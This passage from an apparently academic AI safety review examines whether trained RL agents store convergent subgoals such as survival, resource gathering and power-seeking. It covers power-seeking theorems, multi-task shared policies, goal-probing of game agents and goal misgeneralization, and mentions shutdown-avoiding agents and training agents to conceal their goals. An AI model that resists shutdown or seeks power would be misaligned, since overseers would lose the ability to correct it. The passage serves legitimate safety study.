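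This conflicts with the theorems less than it seems to. In the hub environment, most rewards favor the hub only because the agent can make a further choice after arriving, and Gallow also finds a bias towards later choices. The disagreement is about whether having more choices amounts to survival, resources or power in the ordinary sense, which depends on the decision. It also matters what the agent must give up to pursue these subgoals. Gallow imagines an agent that only wants to bring someone milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk.

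Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to both Gallow and Thorstad and defends part of the thesis. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the first. Survival roughly fits this description, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could usually produce much the same one by doing nothing.

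However, one position's options rarely include all of another's in practice, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can both cover every case and predict what randomly generated agents will tend to choose. His proof uses two positions, shown here with four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. In position B, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6.

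An agent that wants to avoid one outcome and values the other three equally should choose A. If we score the outcome it wants to avoid as 0 and the others as 1, A is worth 1 to this agent and B is worth 5/6. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes should choose B, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3. We would need to know what sort of goals the agents have to predict their choice, because A and B both offer some control.

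Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with nearly any goal would find such power attractive, though it may still turn it down if gaining it requires large sacrifices or if its prospects are already good. He expects the thesis to predict much less in a world where many parties hold each other in check.

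Thorstad objects to the counting itself. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move among but never leave. Dreamland contains a copy of what either room offers, so by the theorem most rearranged rewards favour entering it. Similarly, in the hub environment, replacing the dead end with 97 such states cuts the proportion of rearrangements that favour avoiding them from 75% to 3%.

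If one accepts this result, designers have an easy way to make agents give up their influence on the world. One could instead object that a sensible agent would see that the 97 states are nearly the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this objection, but it also undermines the original argument, which relied on the number of states on each side to predict that agents would avoid shutdown.

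Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. An agent that prefers shutdown is unusual among its variants, but it may never have been close to having the values of the others. He compares this to someone who helps an old woman across the street. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, and each one adds to the number of possible values that favour harm, but this doesn't make the helper any more likely to have been a criminal. Training also shapes an agent's goals, so some rearrangements are far more likely than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count gives every rearrangement equal weight and that designers try to specify good rewards. They reply that it may be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

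Alexander Turner now considers the focus on optimal policies misleading and thinks the original paper wrongly treated reward as what a trained agent pursues. In a later version, he and his colleagues note that a reward function sometimes roughly describes a trained agent's goals, as in chess with a reward for winning, and sometimes doesn't. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan using an internal measure of how good outcomes are. How a network without such a measure behaves depends on which behaviours training strengthened. The curious game agents show that training can strengthen survival under an unusual reward, but they don't show how often this happens.

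### Subgoals that are only partly shared

Some of this dispute matters less in a comparison of trained agents, because the investigator chose the rewards and doesn't have to guess which ones are likely. In a small environment, the investigator can also calculate the best policy for each reward and check which subgoals it includes. Thorstad's objection about unlikely rearrangements doesn't apply if the investigator assigned the rewards at random. Turner's doubts still apply, since an agent may not have learned to pursue the reward it was trained on.

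The choice of rewards can determine whether all agents share a subgoal or only most of them do. All three agents in the earlier example headed for the hub, but with a random reward for every state and a discount rate of 0.9, each agent has a 72.5% chance of going there. Three such agents would all go there 38% of the time, and ten would all go there 4% of the time. If an investigator counts a feature as shared only when every agent has it, "go to the hub" would usually be missing from the shared component of the ten-agent group.

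When most agents share a subgoal, subtracting the average activity leaves a small positive value in those agents and a larger negative one in the agents that lack it. Suppose each network has a direction whose activity is 1 if the agent heads for the hub and 0 if it heads for the dead end. Over many agents the average is 0.725, so subtracting it leaves 0.275 in each agent that heads for the hub and −0.725 in each one that doesn't.

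Researchers who pick rewards by hand will probably get something closer to the three-agent example. They tend to choose tasks that an agent can't complete once it is switched off, such as reaching a target or collecting an object. Survival could then be a subgoal of every agent in the comparison, even if a sizeable minority of all possible rewards would favour shutdown. Gathering resources is more likely to be partly shared, because tasks differ in how much an agent needs and whether collecting it is worth the delay.

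## Experiments with agents built from a shared part and a task-specific part

In a small environment, we can calculate which subgoals agents trained on different rewards should share, but the calculation doesn't show where a trained system stores them. Some reinforcement learning systems are designed with a shared part and a task-specific part. Researchers built them to learn new tasks faster rather than to study what agents want, but they also let us examine what the shared part learns. This depends a lot on how the system combines the two parts.

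### A map that serves every goal

In *Structure in the Space of Value Functions*, Foster and Dayan (2002) used three mazes of 96, 98 and 256 squares, in which any square could be the goal. Each move carried a penalty of 1 until the agent reached the goal, and a fifth of the time the agent made a random move instead of the one it chose. The value of a square is therefore roughly the expected number of moves from there to the goal, so lower values are better.

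When the goal moves, the values change everywhere, but they still jump at the same walls. Foster and Dayan used this to split the values into two parts. The shared part divides the maze into a few fragments and gives each square $x$ a degree of membership $m_i(x)$ in each fragment $i$. The memberships of a square add up to 1 and are the same for every goal. The other part depends on the goal. It consists of one number per fragment, $e_i^g$, the typical cost of reaching goal $g$ from fragment $i$. The model treats each value as a random draw from a mixture of normal distributions, one for each fragment:

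$$P\big(V^g(x)\big) = \sum_i m_i(x)\, \mathcal{N}\big(V^g(x);\, e_i^g,\, \omega\big)$$

The variance $\omega$ is fixed at 10, and the mean value the model assigns to a square is $\sum_i m_i(x)\,e_i^g$. To fit the model, the program picks a goal, finds the best numbers $e_i^g$ for the current fragments, and calculates how well each fragment accounts for the value of each square. It then shifts the memberships slightly toward these results and repeats with another goal.

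When the program was given values for all the goals, the fragments followed the walls of the maze, although it had no information about where the squares were. In the two-room maze of 98 squares, two goals far apart were enough to get a good division, but two goals close together gave a worse one. This makes sense if we describe each square by its distances to the two goals, because neighbouring goals are nearly the same distance from any square and the second distance adds almost nothing. In the four-room maze of 256 squares, a two-level version of the model found nearly the same rooms with four goals as with all 256.

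Agents given the fragments as an extra input also learned to reach new goals faster than agents given random fragments or none.

The shared part here is a map that doesn't encode a preference for any place on it. This is partly because the model multiplies memberships by goal-dependent numbers, so those numbers must hold all the information about how good or bad a place is. Suppose we add a pit that agents can enter but never leave, and give it a cost of 100 for every goal. The pit would probably become its own fragment. The shared part would record which squares belong to it, and each goal's list of numbers would include a 100. An investigator who read the map together with one agent's list would see that the agent has reason to avoid the pit. The common subgoal would disappear only if the investigator also subtracted the average list.

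The method in *Learning to Adapt* (2026) has the same structure. It writes the value of an action $a$ in state $s$ on task $\tau$ as a product, $Q(s,a;\tau) = \phi(s,a)^{\top} w(\tau)$. The features $\phi$ are the same for all tasks and encode the geometry of states and actions, while the weights $w(\tau)$ contain everything specific to the task, including expected future reward. If every task gave the same negative weight to a feature for being switched off, that weight would appear separately in each task's $w(\tau)$, as the pit does.

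Foster and Dayan point out that their model is fitted to match values accurately, while an agent only needs values that lead to the right actions. A small difference in value between neighbouring squares can determine which way the agent should move but have little effect on the fit. They mention that one could look for common structure in policies instead.

### A policy that captures common behaviour

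Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017), in *Distral*, did share a policy. Their method trains one policy $\pi_i$ for each task and one shared policy $\pi_0$, all at the same time, to maximise

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(R_i(a_t,s_t) - c_{\text{KL}} \log\frac{\pi_i(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)} - c_{\text{Ent}} \log \pi_i(a_t\mid s_t)\right)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary reward for task $i$. The second penalises the task policy for departing from the shared one. The log ratio, averaged over actions, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The third term encourages random choices so that the agents keep exploring. The constants $c_{\text{KL}}$ and $c_{\text{Ent}}$ set the strength of the second and third terms.

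If we hold the task policies fixed, the best shared policy in each state is the average of the task policies, weighted by how often each agent visits that state, so an agent that never visits a state doesn't affect the shared policy there.

This weighting matters in the first test, a grid with two rooms joined by a corridor. Each task had its own randomly placed goal. The agents received a reward of 1 for reaching it, and lost 0.1 per step and 0.5 for running into a wall. They observed their location and their previous action. In the corridor, the shared policy learned to keep going in whichever direction the agent was already moving.

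Averaged over all the tasks, going left in the corridor should be about as useful as going right. But an agent already moving right has most likely come from the left room because its goal is on the right. Nearly all agents that reach this state therefore need to keep going right, so continuing to the other room becomes part of the shared policy, even though many agents never need to change rooms on a given run. Crossing the corridor is an instrumental subgoal because the agents earn no reward for it. The shared component contains both this subgoal and knowledge of how the corridor runs.

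For this grid the policies were tables with one entry per state. The network version of the method shows more directly what an investigator would lose by deleting the shared part. It has two columns, one shared network that gives each action a score $h(a\mid s)$ and one network per task that gives it a score $f_i(a\mid s)$. The agent's action probabilities come from the sum:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, h(a\mid s) + \beta f_i(a\mid s)\big)$$

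Here $\alpha = c_{\text{KL}}/(c_{\text{KL}}+c_{\text{Ent}})$ and $\beta = 1/(c_{\text{KL}}+c_{\text{Ent}})$. The shared column alone defines the shared policy, so $h$ equals $\log \pi_0$ up to a constant. Rearranging gives the contribution of the task column:

$$\beta f_i(a\mid s) = \log \pi_i(a\mid s) - \alpha \log \pi_0(a\mid s) + \text{constant}$$

Suppose every agent moving right in the corridor continues with probability 95% and turns back with probability 5%, a difference of about 3 in the scores. The shared policy then has the same probabilities. If $\alpha = 1$, meaning there is no exploration term, the two logarithms cancel and the task column gives both actions equal scores, so deleting the shared column would hide the subgoal completely.

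The 3D experiments that included the exploration term used $\alpha = 0.5$. At this value, only half of the difference cancels, so the task column still favours carrying on by 1.5, which on its own gives an 82% probability of carrying on. An investigator who looked only at the task column would underestimate the subgoal but still detect it.

At either setting, the agent still chooses between rooms after the deletion. If half of the agents prefer to go through the door and half prefer to stay, the shared policy gives both actions the same score, and each agent's whole preference is in its own column. An investigator would see the agent prefer one room, show little or no preference in the corridor, and then head for its goal square. With a map, the investigator could easily work out the route through the corridor.

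The sum alone doesn't determine how the scores are divided between the columns. We could add any number to an action's score in the shared column and subtract it from that action's score in every task column, and the agents would behave the same. The KL penalty pulls common behaviour into the shared column. Teh and colleagues also trained a two-column network without the penalty, as a baseline, and found it unstable across runs. Without the penalty, an investigator couldn't assume that the shared column holds what the agents have in common.

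The shared policy also almost never moves up or down in the narrow corridor, where doing so would mean hitting a wall. This is the closest thing in the experiment to avoiding harm. It doesn't show that the agents came to share a protective subgoal absent from their rewards, because every agent loses 0.5 for hitting a wall, whatever its goal.

### Harder tasks and later tests

Teh and colleagues then tested Distral in first-person 3D environments. They compared it with three versions of A3C, a standard actor-critic method: one network per task, one network for all tasks, and the two-column network without the KL penalty.

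In the first set, each of eight tasks had its own fixed maze. The Distral agents learned faster than all three baselines and ended with higher scores. The second set had four navigation tasks, including one where agents had to bring objects back to their starting point, and the maps changed every episode. Distral did better here too. In both sets, the two-column versions did best.

The third set consisted of eight laser-tag levels, in which agents tagged computer-controlled opponents. Forcing agents to share behaviour helps less when tasks have less in common, and these levels differed a lot, with some requiring skills such as jumping. The strongest baseline was now A3C trained separately on each task. Distral was not significantly better than this baseline, but it clearly beat the single network trained on all the tasks. The versions of Distral with fully separate networks did better than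 those with a shared column, especially early in training.

Laser tag is also where we might hope to find shared subgoals such as avoiding danger, because it has opponents. Teh and colleagues tested the shared policy on its own for the mazes and the navigation tasks but not for laser tag, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether the policy learned such subgoals there.

Le and Ta (2023), in *Distill Knowledge in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Optimal-Transport Regularization*, ran Distral in three small grids that differ in how much the tasks share. In the first, both agents must pass through a long zigzag corridor. In the second, the goals lie in different parts of one maze and require conflicting moves. The third has two separate mazes with one goal in each. An agent that starts in the wrong maze can't reach its goal, so the best it can do is avoid the walls. The average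 returns over six runs were as follows.

| Grid | Trained separately | Distral | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zigzag corridor | 1.5 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| Conflicting goals | −0.7 | 0.1 | 7.3 |
| Separate mazes | −7.6 | −4.6 | −2.2 |

The gain in the corridor fits the two-room result. The gain in the separate mazes is more surprising, since Le and Ta designed those mazes to share as little as possible. Learning to avoid walls in every maze may explain some of the gain, but Le and Ta measured returns, not the contents of the shared policy. The results also vary a lot between runs.

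Researchers have since applied distillation, the step that trains a shared policy to imitate the task policies, to language models. *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026) starts with models that each learned one task by reinforcement learning and combines them into a single model that matches their performance. It also describes a problem with the usual objective for imitating several experts, which rewards the combined model for covering everything the experts do. In a toy example, a model that solves neither of two tasks scores better on this objective than one that solves both.

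Distral's shared policy comes from the same kind of objective. At the door, it would give equal probability to going through and staying, which no individual agent does. A shared policy can therefore contain a blend of the agents' different aims as well as the subgoals they agree on.

### How much an action reveals about the goal

Distral's shared policy receives the same observations as the agents. If it can recognise the task from the screen, as it might with eight fixed mazes, it could learn a separate behaviour for each. Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, prevent this by hiding information about the goal from the shared policy, which they call the default policy. The agent observes its goal and incurs a KL penalty for departing from the default. The best default policy is the agent's average behaviour over all situations that look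 the same when the goal is hidden. They write that this policy will learn behaviour that is "generally useful regardless of the current goal".

We can measure how much of an agent's behaviour is left over for the goal to explain. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) defines the information an action $A$ carries about the goal $G$ when we already know the state $S$. In a single state $s$ it is

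$$I(A;G\mid S=s) = \sum_g p(g\mid s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s,g)\,\log_2\frac{\pi(a\mid s,g)}{\bar\pi(a\mid s)}$$

where $\bar\pi(a\mid s) = \sum_g p(g\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid s,g)$ is the average policy over the goals that bring an agent to this state. The inner sum is the KL divergence between what the agent does with goal $g$ and what it does on average.

Suppose that all the goals call for the same action probabilities, so that $\pi(a\mid s,g) = q(a)$ for every $g$. The average policy is then

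$$\bar\pi(a\mid s) = \sum_g p(g\mid s)\, q(a) = q(a)$$

The ratio inside the logarithm is 1 for every action, so its logarithm is 0 and the information is zero. Conversely, a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, so the total can be zero only if every goal that occurs in the state leads to the same behaviour.

When all the agents pursue a common subgoal in the same way, their actions therefore carry no information about their goals. A default policy can copy those actions perfectly, and a method that looks only for differences in behaviour will find none. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a policy that receives only a compressed version of the goal. Its shortfall from the policy with full information is the sum of two terms, one for imperfect learning and one for the information about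 the action that the compression lost. If the compression removes the goal entirely, the second term equals the measure above, and training cannot reduce it.

The result is quite different for subgoals that most agents share. In the earlier environment, 72.5% of random rewards favour the hub and the rest favour the dead end. If each agent always makes its best choice, the action carries an average of 0.85 bits of information about the reward, not far below the maximum of 1 bit for two options. As with subtracting the average, the unusual agents stand out most, since heading for the dead end gives $\log_2(1/0.275) = 1.86$ bits and heading for the hub gives only $\log_2(1/0.725) = 0.46$. If 99% of rewards favoured the hub, the action would carry an average of 0.08 bits.

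The result also depends on whether we compare actions or values. Hyeon and colleagues describe an agent on a number line that can move one step left or right. A goal one step to the left has the same value as a goal one step to the right, but the agent needs opposite actions to reach them. Goals one step and five steps to the right have different values but require the same action, so we would find something specific to each agent if we compared values, but not if we compared actions.

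In a simulated robot task with four cubes, Hyeon and colleagues replaced a goal representation learned from values with one learned from actions, and the success rate rose from 1% to 28%.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) studies how much an observer can learn about a person's goal from everything that happens while the person pursues it. This depends on how many distinct behaviours the possible goals produce over a whole run. If a hundred goals lead to only two behaviours, the observer learns at most one bit, but would need about 6.6 bits to tell all the goals apart.

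They also simulated 50,000 random one-step situations with five goals and eight actions. In a third of them, at least two goals had the same best action. This overlap reduced the observer's information about the goal by only 0.14 bits on average, out of the 2.32 bits needed to identify it, while chance in the outcomes reduced it by 1.69 bits. One-step situations have no intermediate steps, so these overlaps are coincidences and not subgoals. When agents in the corridor make the same move, it is because of how the rooms are laid out.

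Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the measure stays the same if we swap the labels of the goals, so that a person who pursues one goal always gets the outcome of another. We can therefore learn from differences between agents that their goals differ without learning what the goals are.

### What default policies learned

Galashov and colleagues tested their method on simulated bodies, including a four-legged walker with 8 motors and a humanoid with 21. In most of these experiments, the default policy received only information about the body, such as joint angles.

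One task was to walk to a target that moved elsewhere whenever the agent reached it. The KL divergence between the four-legged agent and its default policy was low while the agent walked between targets, but rose sharply near each one, where the agent had to stop and turn. The default policy learned walking, which is useful for every target, but the turns depended on where the next target was. The specific component that a comparison recovers would similarly show where the agent changes course, but not how it gets from one place to the next.

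Other tasks come closer to the subgoals that worry safety researchers. In one, the four-legged walker collected apples in a maze, and the default policy sped up learning considerably. But the apples were the reward, so collecting them was the terminal goal. The default policy also couldn't have learned to look for apples, because it received only information about the walker's body.

A task in which the walker had to push a box to one of several targets is more informative. The walker has to reach the box first, so reaching it is a subgoal common to all the targets. A default policy that observes only joint angles can't represent this subgoal, because it has no information about where the box is. When Galashov and colleagues added the box's position to the default policy's observations, the agents learned faster on a version of this task. We would expect this if the default policy had learned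 to approach the box, though they didn't examine its behaviour directly.

So the designer's choice of what to hide from the shared part determines which subgoals can become shared. Hiding only the goal would allow the shared part to learn all the common subgoals, while hiding everything except the agent's body limits it to ways of moving.

Galashov and colleagues also trained agents on 30 first-person tasks with 648 possible actions. The simplest default policy observed nothing, so it could only learn how often the agents took each action. It moved forward 70% of the time and backward 10%, and it turned right more often than left. They suggest that turning the same way at every junction helped the agents follow walls and avoid going in circles. All learned default policies did better than a default that chose actions uniformly. This advantage disappeared with a smaller, hand-picked set of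 actions, and it was small or absent for simple bodies and for tasks with frequent rewards.

The KL penalty makes all these systems imperfect evidence about agents trained on reward alone. Galashov and colleagues show that the penalty is an upper bound on the information that actions carry about the goal, so training rewards the agent for letting its goal affect its actions as little as possible. Agents trained this way may therefore behave alike where agents trained on reward alone would not. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions* uses the same information measure deliberately, to train an agent either to signal its goal or to conceal it.

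### Networks without a built-in split

Ordinary multi-task training has no such penalty and no separate shared part. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (Liu, Laux and colleagues, 2026) examined two networks trained this way. One collected objects of a given colour in a grid world, and the other steered a simulated underwater vehicle to a given species, such as a crab or an octopus. Each network received the task as an extra input.

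For each task, Liu and colleagues searched for a small set of weights that could reproduce the network's value estimates with all other weights set to zero, then compared the sets. Of the weights that at least one task needed, 96.8% in the grid world and 98.2% in the underwater simulation were shared by all tasks. Only about 1.5% were used by a single task, and of these, 81% and 85% respectively were connections from the input that specifies the task.

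If the same holds for networks in general, only a tiny part of the network depends on the goal, and most of what an agent does on the way to its goal would fall in the shared part. That would make the objection from common subgoals more serious. But two tasks can share weights without sharing features. Once the information "find the crab" has entered the network, it can pass through weights that also carry "find the octopus" on other runs. Those weights count as shared even though the activations differ between tasks, and an investigator could still see that difference by comparing the activations.

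Each of the two networks also trained on closely related tasks, and the underwater one had learned a poor policy that performed about the same on all of them. Because both networks learned several tasks at once, each could reuse weights across its tasks, which agents that train separately on different rewards can't do.

Across all these systems, the evidence is strongest for moving around. Rooms, corridors and walking all appeared in shared parts, where the researchers could inspect them. The only evidence for gathering resources is the box, which is at most distantly related, and there is nothing comparable for survival. In most of the tasks, agents could not be destroyed and did not need to stock up on anything, so these subgoals had little chance to appear in either part.

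## Searches for goals inside trained game agents

Most agents have no built-in division like Distral's, so researchers have to look for the goal in an ordinary network. Several have tried this with small game-playing agents. Their results bear on the objection's second premise, that training stores subgoals as features. If it doesn't, there are no subgoal features for the comparison to discard.

### Reading the goal from a change in the weights

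An AI safety researcher who writes as Jozdien tried to locate an agent's objective by changing it. The idea was to train an agent on one reward until it had learned its environment well, then continue training it on another. With the environment already learned, the second round might mainly change the agent's objective. If so, comparing the weights before and after that round would show where the network stores the objective.

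This failed, Jozdien argues, because the method only makes sense if the agent works out its policy as it acts, from an objective and its knowledge of the environment. If training writes the policy into the weights directly, a new reward also changes the policy, and the change in the objective (if the network has one) is mixed with the other changes. Retraining can also change the world model, for example by adding detail to the parts of the environment that matter for the new reward.

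A follow-up test reversed the weight change, but the resulting agent showed no visible sign of the expected inclination. Jozdien concluded that the test had wrongly assumed a linear relation between weights and reward, in which reversing the change in the weights also reverses the change in the objective.

Jozdien then suggested retraining several copies of the first agent, each on a different reward, and averaging the weight changes. If the rewards differ enough, some of the unrelated changes should cancel out. This remained a proposal.

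What such an average would contain depends on how we take it. Write the weight change in copy $i$ as

$$\Delta_i = c + g_i + n_i$$

where $c$ is common to all the copies, $g_i$ comes from the copy's own reward, and $n_i$ comes from accidents of the training run. Averaging removes most of $n_i$, but it also removes most of $g_i$. If the $g_i$ are perpendicular and have length 1, their average has length 0.5 for four copies and 0.1 for a hundred. That leaves $c$, which includes any subgoal that all the new rewards strengthen. We could instead average the sizes of the changes and ignore their signs, so that the $g_i$ no longer cancel. This would show which weights are most involved in changing goals, but not what any of the goals are.

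Neither average would reveal a subgoal that the first agent already had and all the new rewards preserve. If the first agent learned to avoid a pit, and every copy has to avoid it too, retraining need not change the relevant weights. The subgoal could then be missing from every $\Delta_i$, and so from the part they have in common.

The first agent's terminal goal may survive in the copies as well. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black diamond. Some agents learned one goal and others two in sequence. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 episodes per pair. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. When each object was given a fitted score for each agent, the scores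 predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting.

Agents that had learned two goals in sequence still valued features of the first object after the second stage, even if the second object didn't have those features. If retrained copies of one agent also behave this way, they could all retain part of its original goal, and subtracting what the copies share would hide that part. Brown and Young compared the agents' behaviour, not their activations, so we don't know how the networks stored these values.

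### Probes and transplants in a survival game

One researcher in a fellowship programme on AI safety looked for subgoals in an agent trained to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent earns reward for a series of achievements, which require it to survive, fight monsters, gather resources and make tools. The researcher trained a transformer with about 5 million weights for a billion steps.

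The first search used linear probes, simple models trained here to predict from the agent's activations what it would go for next, such as an item or achievement. The probes were highly accurate, but so were baseline probes given only the agent's observation, because its surroundings and inventory often make it clear what to do next. Adding the directions found by the probes to the agent's activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

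The researcher concluded that the agent does not seem to represent explicit goals in its activations. The probe results alone do not establish this, since a network could have a goal feature that contains only information an observer could get from the screen. But if the probes had found such a feature, and the agent used it to choose its actions, we would expect the intervention to have had some effect.

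The second search was of the agent's weights. The researcher retrained copies of the agent on narrower rewards, such as killing cows or gathering coal, most of which are useful steps in the ordinary game. The researcher then transplanted a small part of each copy's weights back into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the network, were enough for the original agent to do as well on the new reward as the fully retrained copy.

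The researcher interprets these weights as reflexes tied to particular goals. Retraining on coal may strengthen a tendency to gather coal that the agent had already learned. If so, earlier training had stored this subgoal as a habit in the weights rather than as a goal the agent represents and reasons about. Someone who compares only activations might see the subgoal's effects on the agent's actions but find no feature for it.

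Only a small part of the network needs to differ between goals, which is convenient for the comparison method. But an agent that hunts cows also has to stay alive, and most of whatever the original agent had learned about survival was probably in the 99% of weights that the transplant left unchanged. The researcher measured reward, so the experiment doesn't show how the transplants affected survival.

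In a smaller experiment, another researcher trained one agent on two rewards, switching between them every 15 rounds of data collection. The agent moved around a 4×4 grid with three keys and a moving obstacle. One reward gave nearly 1 for picking up the purple key, the other gave nearly 1 for the blue key, and each gave 0.1 for any other key. Hitting the obstacle gave −1 under both rewards.

At first, the agent needed more than 15 rounds to learn either task. Later it usually got back to an average reward of 0.9 to 0.95 within 15 rounds of each switch. Results were similar across ten random seeds, although some runs got worse for a while before recovering. So the network kept something useful for both tasks. The researcher suspected a separate goal component but had not yet looked for one or tried to edit it. The agent might just have kept its ability to move, dodge the obstacle and pick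 up keys, and relearned which colour to prefer.

Comparing the purple and blue versions of this agent would probably show that dodging the obstacle is represented in the component they share. But both rewards penalise collisions directly, so the comparison wouldn't show what happens to a subgoal that the agent pursues only as a means to another goal.

### Subtracting the cheese

Other researchers have found features in a game agent that clearly affect where it goes. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agents often went to the corner anyway. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of these networks, trained with the cheese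 in the top-right 5×5 squares. In mazes where this agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time.

Mini and colleagues found 11 of 128 channels about halfway through the network that track the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely action at the decision point in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. They could also often send the agent to a chosen part of the maze by setting just one of 32,768 activations to a high value.

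They then computed a "cheese vector" for each maze:

$$v = h(\text{maze with cheese}) - h(\text{same maze without cheese})$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations at that layer with the agent at its starting position. Subtracting $v$ from the activations as the agent ran through 100 mazes made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese. The agent still headed for the top right.

In most of the mazes shown, subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the agent. The vector therefore seems to represent "there is cheese here" more than a desire for cheese. This would explain why adding the vector did not make the agent seek cheese more often, since the network already had that information. It would also explain why a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the first.

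This experiment compares two inputs to one network rather than several networks on the same input, but the subtraction works the same way. Both versions of the maze have the same walls and corner, so the difference contains little about them and doesn't show that the agent is also drawn to the corner. An investigator who took the cheese vector for the agent's whole goal would be wrong in the mazes where the agent ignores the cheese.

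The pull towards the corner isn't a convergent subgoal, because reaching the corner doesn't help an agent get cheese that is elsewhere. But it shows how a comparison can miss part of what an agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 such networks, with the cheese in regions of different sizes. Mini and colleagues analysed what made the agent go for the cheese in 13 of them, and every agent was more likely to do so when the cheese was close to the corner. A comparison of these networks would probably count the pull towards the corner as shared.

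The network also stores its goals redundantly. Moving the cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must respond to the cheese too. Mini and colleagues made a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a version in which the agent could get further into the top right. Adding this vector strengthened the pull towards the corner, but subtracting it did not weaken it. So deleting one shared direction may not remove a subgoal from the rest of the network. An investigator might still find traces of the subgoal, but couldn't tell from them how strong it is.

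Some networks also represent an agent's needs. *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System* (2025) describes simulated foragers that stay further apart when they have more resources. The researchers held a single forager's resource level at four fixed values. Two of the hidden units they plotted shifted as the level fell, while another stayed the same. This shows that a trained network can track a need, and the paper reports evidence that the signal affects when the foragers gather. However, the signal is knowledge about the agent's own state, while the subgoal is the tendency to act when resources are low. If all the agents in a comparison had both the knowledge and the tendency, the shared component would contain both.

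### Working the subgoals out again

An investigator with a map and the right terminal goal may be able to rederive a lost subgoal, such as the hub in the three-agent example. A planning agent may do the same calculation whenever it acts. In that case, its weights need to contain only a terminal goal and a world model.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines how a network plans in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network has no built-in planner, but it learned to plan in training. Some of its channels mark the squares from which a box or the player will later move in a particular direction. The network builds routes from these marks, extending them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into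 an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and deletes the last few steps, so that another route can replace it.

The network relies on these plans. When Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased what 59 of these path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the stored contents of the 37 other channels in the same way reduced it by 10.5%. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers edited the plans themselves. They marked some squares as ones the player would never step onto and added a direction at another square, which changed the agent's planned route.

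A subgoal that the agent recomputes can still appear in its activations while it is running. If two Sokoban agents with different targets have to make the same first push, both will mark it in their plans, and subtraction could remove it. But this push is part of the plan for one level, and the investigator can find it again by solving that level.

Doing this outside a game requires a world model, since the investigator can't just look up the rules. Richens and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable agent's policy contains one. Their theorem is about agents that take a goal as an instruction and can pursue sequences of up to $n$ subgoals. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. An investigator can then estimate the probability $P$ of any transition from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

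$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and a $\delta$ of 0.1, this gives about 0.11 for sequences of 50 subgoals and 0.03 for sequences of 500.

The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a lock opens with an unknown probability. We tell the agent to try it 100 times and to bring about either "it opens at most 60 times" or "it opens more than 60 times". Each goal requires a different first action. A capable agent picks the goal that is more likely to succeed. By repeating this with other thresholds, we can estimate how often the lock opens from the point where the agent's choice changes.

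This helps the counter-argument because the investigator reads the world model from the policy instead of having to find it in the shared component, where it is mixed with common subgoals. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states. This version recovered the transitions with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

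However, the theorem doesn't fully cover the cases that matter most here. It assumes the agent can reach every state from every other state, which isn't true if one of the states is being permanently switched off. The relative error can also be large for very unlikely transitions, so a capable agent may not have learned about a rare hazard. And each agent in a comparison usually has one fixed reward, while the method needs an agent's responses to many different goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that the policy may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities if the agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, though such an agent would have little use for subgoals.

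They also stress that the theorem shows the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. If the agent acts from habit, the investigator's plan will predict only what a good planner with the same goal would do.

### Subgoals that outlast their purpose

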